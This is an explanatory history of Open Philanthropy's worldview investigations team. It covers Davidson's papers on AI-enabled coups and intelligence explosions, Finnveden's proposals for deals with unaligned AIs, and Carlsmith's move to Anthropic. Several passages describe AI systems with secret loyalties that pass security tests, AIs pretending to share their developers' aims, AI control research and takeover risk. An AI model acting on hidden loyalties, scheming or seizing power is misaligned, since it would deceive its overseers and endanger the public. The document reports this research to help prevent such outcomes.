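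Most simply, a head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could also give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might then pass every security test and still turn on the government that bought them. This loyalty could also spread, because AI systems will help build their successors.

A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself. This would give it the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, which it could use to build up power until it could stage a coup. The argument for this route rests partly on Davidson's work on takeoff. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a small lead could soon be far ahead of everyone else.

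"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Models that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties, and auditors should look for such loyalties in the models, their training data and the code. Security should protect against even a company's own senior executives. The paper also recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems.

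"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and that no one person direct enough AI systems to seize power. It also advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless this is needed to reduce other risks.

These rules would bind the people who have to adopt them, and a leader trying to seize power could remove them. "AI-Enabled Coups" therefore recommends adopting them early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt a coup and each leader has a reason to support protections against the others. That reason will weaken if one company or government pulls ahead. Sharing powerful AI more widely would also give more people the means to do harm.

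The proposals rely heavily on how AI systems respond to bad orders. In 2026 Davidson addressed this subject more directly in *The importance of AI character*, which he wrote with MacAskill, and in a separate paper on how AI should advise people on important decisions.

### How fast software could improve itself

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covered better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together. In 2025 he looked at what better software alone could do once AI had fully automated AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Hadshar and MacAskill, also considers AI taking over the factories that make its chips, and the supply of machines and raw materials those factories need. Cotra recommends it because people discuss this much less than AI improving its own software.

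With better software, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on what Davidson calls *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.2, doubling that effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows.

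In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also had to guess how much AI would speed up research at the start, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These figures are rough, since the range for *r* includes values at which progress would slow down. In another paper, published in September 2026, Davidson argued that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

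By then AI was already speeding up research at the leading companies. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of this speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic had probably crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic had said only that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson uses *r* to try to estimate whether it would compound.

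### Finnveden and deals with AIs

Finnveden was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he joined Open Philanthropy. In January 2024 he published lists of projects outside alignment that could help the arrival of transformative AI go well. The lists included projects on cooperation with AI and the rights of digital minds (Forethought, *Lukas Finnveden*).

Finnveden describes himself in his forum profile as a research analyst at Redwood Research and gives no reason for the move. Redwood is best known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to undermine the people in charge. His research on making deals with misaligned AIs fits well there because it also assumes that alignment may have failed.

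Two pieces that grew out of his work at Open Philanthropy appeared in August 2025. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, he considers whether people could reduce the risk of takeover by offering an unaligned AI something it wants. An AI with only a small chance of seizing power might prefer a reliable reward later to a gamble now. In return, it could reveal that its aims differ from its developer's, or do honest work on safety. An AI confident of seizing power would have much less reason to accept, so the offer would have to come early.

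The AI would also have to believe the offer, which is the subject of *Being honest with AIs*. Developers control what a model sees and remembers, and they often test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Finnveden suggests that a company could choose a special phrase and promise never to lie in a message that contains it. The company would have to teach its models about the promise, leave the phrase out of its deceptive tests, and keep its word even when a lie might help it catch a dangerous model.

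## Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic and what remained of the team

Joe Carlsmith, who had come to lead the worldview investigations team, left Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025. He was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, where he would help design the constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave and what it should value. Davidson and Finnveden had already left, and Cotra followed in December. By then Open Philanthropy had written almost nothing about the team in its annual reviews for three years. In 2026 the organisation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, began looking for AI strategy researchers again.

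### The team after 2022

Karnofsky had used the annual reviews to set the team's tasks and report its progress. Berger wrote the later ones. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, he listed Davidson's takeoff report among the year's publications and noted that Carlsmith was still blogging, but did not mention the team. The main text of *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) did not mention the team either. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) named Carlsmith only in a list of publications and media appearances, for an essay on what it would mean to "solve" the alignment problem and a podcast interview.

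The team may still have been working. The reviews were mostly about grants, and Carlsmith published his long report on scheming in 2023. As late as July 2025, his Open Philanthropy staff page listed him as "Senior Research Analyst, Global Catastrophic Risks Worldview Investigations".

Still, Open Philanthropy now made some of its biggest decisions about AI largely for other reasons. In early 2024 Berger explained why it hoped to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years. Its available assets had fallen by half in 2022 and had recovered only half of the loss, so it had to be choosier. That hurt global health most, because many projects there were only just good enough to fund. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund had also more than halved the amount Berger expected Open Philanthropy and other funders together to spend on catastrophic risks. Neither reason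 depended on a forecast about AI, but a third did. Rapid progress had led Berger to expect more from the technology, though he noted that some colleagues had expected it all along.

The team had worked hardest on how soon transformative AI would arrive, and that question still mattered a great deal. In March 2025 Berger called it a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, to spend significantly faster on AI risk.

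### The Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to challenge its beliefs about AI in an essay contest with six prizes totaling $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Entrants could write about how likely AGI was by 2043, or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest also gave people somewhere to send essays they had started for a much larger competition on the subject, which the FTX Future Fund had been running when it collapsed.

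The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, who stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one person's beliefs. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it changed a judge's mind about AGI's arrival or its dangers, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts. After four years of worldview investigations, the judges' own starting estimates still ranged from about 10% to 45% on AGI's arrival and, with a tenfold difference, from about 5% to 50% on its dangers.

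David Thorstad, a reader, asked for outside judges because Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally held strong and unusual views about AI. Jason Schukraft, who worked on the contest, replied that he worried about groupthink too, but that the essays were supposed to change the staff's thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. Several readers agreed with him. Critics answered that arguments which persuade Open Philanthropy's staff are not necessarily good, and that a like-minded group choosing among essays would probably confirm its own views. Schukraft's reply explains why some of the judges had to be staff, but not why all of them did.

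The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft named the winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. They were mostly more sceptical about AI risk than the staff. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing that financial markets were not pricing in AGI within 30 years. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that the chance of an AI only pretending to share its developers' aims was less than 1% by default. Carlsmith was much more worried about a very similar danger in his report on scheming that year.

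Schukraft stressed that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and that another panel could reasonably have picked different ones. He later told a reader that the essays had not changed the judges' views much.

He thought the best recent challenge came from outside the contest. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters and subject experts debated the chances of global catastrophes. The forecasters have since done badly on the pace of AI. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most forecasters or experts had predicted, and that people who expected AGI soon had been much more accurate than he had.

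### A second research team

By October 2023 Schukraft was leading a cause prioritization team for global catastrophic risks, which was only a couple of months old. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session for potential job applicants, he said the team was comparing grants on AI with grants on pandemics, roughly estimating what different kinds of grants achieve, and thinking about how to forecast and test the next generation of AI models. Most of its members had been working on global health less than a year earlier.

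Schukraft said these calculations depended heavily on what one believed about AI, and that Open Philanthropy had no "house view" on AI timelines or the chance of catastrophe. His team might therefore survey senior staff from time to time to see how their answers varied. This is a more modest project than the worldview investigations, because a survey can show how much staff disagree but doesn't examine the arguments to find out who is right.

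### Why Carlsmith left

Carlsmith explained his move in a long post on 3 November 2025. He was proud that the team had followed GiveWell's example and written for readers who wanted to check its work. He described this as a bet that letting readers check the work would make the team's own thinking healthier. He had once hoped for a chance to work out what he thought about AI, and was grateful to have had nearly seven years to do it. He mentioned no dispute with Open Philanthropy and did not say what would happen to the team.

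Carlsmith's reasons for leaving all concerned Anthropic. He thought it might be where he could do the most to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, but he was not confident of this and wanted to find out first-hand. He had spent years writing about AI companies from a distance. He was also finishing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, and wanted to learn what his fairly abstract plan had missed.

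An obvious objection to working on a constitution, if the main worry is AI takeover, is that a model that tries to take over will probably be disobeying its constitution, so better wording may not help. Writing a rule against taking over the world is easy compared with building an AI that reliably follows it. A second version of the objection grants that the rule is also hard to write, because a powerful AI might follow the words to a result that nobody wanted, as when King Midas got his wish. But it holds that developers are on course to fail first at making AIs obey, so they should work on that.

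Carlsmith had some sympathy with both versions, especially the first. He replied that even obedient models carry some risk of catastrophe, and that a lot of behaviour falls ambiguously between following a constitution and flagrantly breaking it. He also expected a constitution's content to affect how well a model could be trained to follow it. A constitution can also protect against dangers other than misalignment, such as people using AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had recommended using such documents this way in their paper on AI-enabled coups.

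### Should people worried about AI work at AI companies?

Carlsmith also addressed the general case against people like him joining companies like Anthropic. Many people who worry about AI think these companies do more harm than good, because they speed up the AI race and may eventually build something that destroys humanity. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, although he was less sure of this than he would have liked. A leading AI company can study the most powerful models, publish evidence that they are dangerous, set an example for the industry and argue for regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted that this comparison could be misleading, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist.

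He was wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly damage its business. This concession matters because the most valuable things a careful company could do, such as stopping work on a dangerous model, are often the most expensive. Anthropic's later record is mixed on this point, since it dropped its implied promise to pause but also chose to delay training its next model.

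Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on whether Anthropic was good overall. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and thought they were right to be there. He wrote that joining a harmful organisation usually strengthens it, but that a particular job can have the opposite effect.

Other critics believe the priority should be to slow or stop AI development, and that this is easier to pursue from outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but argued that most plans for a slowdown are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He added that some of the most useful work inside companies, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, also makes restraint more likely.

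Carlsmith had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. Concentrating them in one company could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave too few for governments and nonprofits. Carlsmith thought this was a real problem and accepted that he was making it worse, but he thought he could do this particular work better at Anthropic than anywhere else. Karnofsky had joined ten months before him, so two of the people most closely associated with the worldview investigations now worked there.

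A job at an AI company could also stop Carlsmith from saying what he thinks. Before he accepted, he and Anthropic agreed that the company would have to approve what he published about his work there. He could write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and he would keep Anthropic's communications staff informally updated. He knew that informal pressure and lack of time might restrict him anyway, and said that if they did, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

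A gradual change in Carlsmith's beliefs is harder to guard against. He had already published many of his main views on AI, so he and his readers can compare his later opinions with those, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something from them.

Carlsmith did not want anyone to take his move as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. He trusted its attitude to safety more than some competitors', but believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than its typical employee or leader. He also thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

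### Joining despite the danger

In the same post Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future, which is in line with his 2022 estimate. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

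Carlsmith also did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the best plan he could, which had made him more pessimistic. That plan relied on either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling a superintelligent system did not require big scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to use weaker AIs to make those advances very quickly, even though the AIs might be unreliable or working against them. Researchers also could not learn by trial and error from a failure that ended in AI takeover.

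Carlsmith concluded that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. But he did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own, partly because some of its competitors seemed determined to continue regardless. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should leave the race and devote itself to advocacy or to alignment research it would share freely. He wished he were more confident that it would.

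Readers asked what would have to happen for Anthropic to drop out. Carlsmith had named no conditions in his post, and Karnofsky had also declined to reduce the decision to a fixed rule. Another reader asked why Carlsmith had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it was safe. Carlsmith replied that he was unsure what kind of public support should be necessary once a technology was safe, but that he supported the right kind of global ban and might still sign.

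### The dispute over shares

In the comments, one reader objected to Carlsmith's accepting shares in Anthropic, arguing that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that they could not remember thinking about the shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee conceded this, but thought that friends, status and a stable job biased them much more than shares did.

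Others thought Carlsmith's case was special because outsiders might one day need to trust him. One commenter agreed that outsiders would prefer him to own no shares, but thought colleagues might listen more to a warning from him if he stood to lose money along with them.

Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real and refusing the shares would remove much of it, though a salary can also make people afraid to cause trouble. But he thought it was too much money to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, the freedom to change jobs or pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He was unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff had to give up their shares without other compensation, for example, talented researchers who cared about money might choose to work on making AI more powerful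 instead.

He decided to accept the shares for now, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares later if that seemed right. He was unusually frank about his own interests. The plan's weakness is that he will make the later decision when he has more to lose and has spent more time among colleagues who own shares.

Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* page describes him in 2026 as working on Claude's constitution and still writing independently about philosophy and the future.

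### What Coefficient Giving has instead

In his March 2026 letter, Berger said he was very sad to lose Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith. He also saw it as a good sign that organisations such as Forethought and METR could now host this kind of work, some of which Coefficient Giving could fund. But Coefficient Giving still needed its own researchers to turn big ideas into grants. Berger gave the example of a good theoretical paper on using AI to do safety research, which is far from a plan for spending money on it.

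In a footnote, Berger called rebuilding an AI research team "a potential priority" for the year. The word "rebuilding" suggests that he no longer thought he had one. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced that the old team closed, or when.

In June the organisation advertised for senior researchers at salaries of $319,500 to $416,000. In the advertisement, *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, Coefficient Giving's leaders admitted that they lacked the time or specialised knowledge to answer many of the questions behind their decisions, such as where to set the bar for grants and how fast to spend. They wanted one senior person to work on these questions with Oehlsen, who runs the catastrophic risks division, and thought they might later build a small team around that person. Unlike the worldview investigations, the job was mainly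 to advise the leadership, and the advertisement did not mention publishing research for outsiders to check.

A newer team under Claire Zabel also had research jobs. It plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, which is plausible within one to four years according to the advertisement. The worldview investigations began with the question of whether transformative AI had even a modest chance of arriving by 2036. Zabel's team looks for the projects that would matter most if it arrives soon, and will write a proposal for an organisation that does not yet exist and then find someone to start it. The team also does some strategic research to decide what to fund.

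The division's other teams work on AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, and training people for these fields. The advertisement lists neither a worldview investigations team nor the cause prioritization team that Schukraft led in 2023. Coefficient Giving was also hiring for a Cause Prioritization team in 2026, but those hires would help launch and evaluate work on global health and wellbeing.

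Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, Oehlsen wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that she expected the year's total to exceed $1 billion. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Some of the money pays for research close to the old team's interests, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. Oehlsen described Zabel's team and the continued hiring of grantmakers, but did not say whether she had found her senior researcher.
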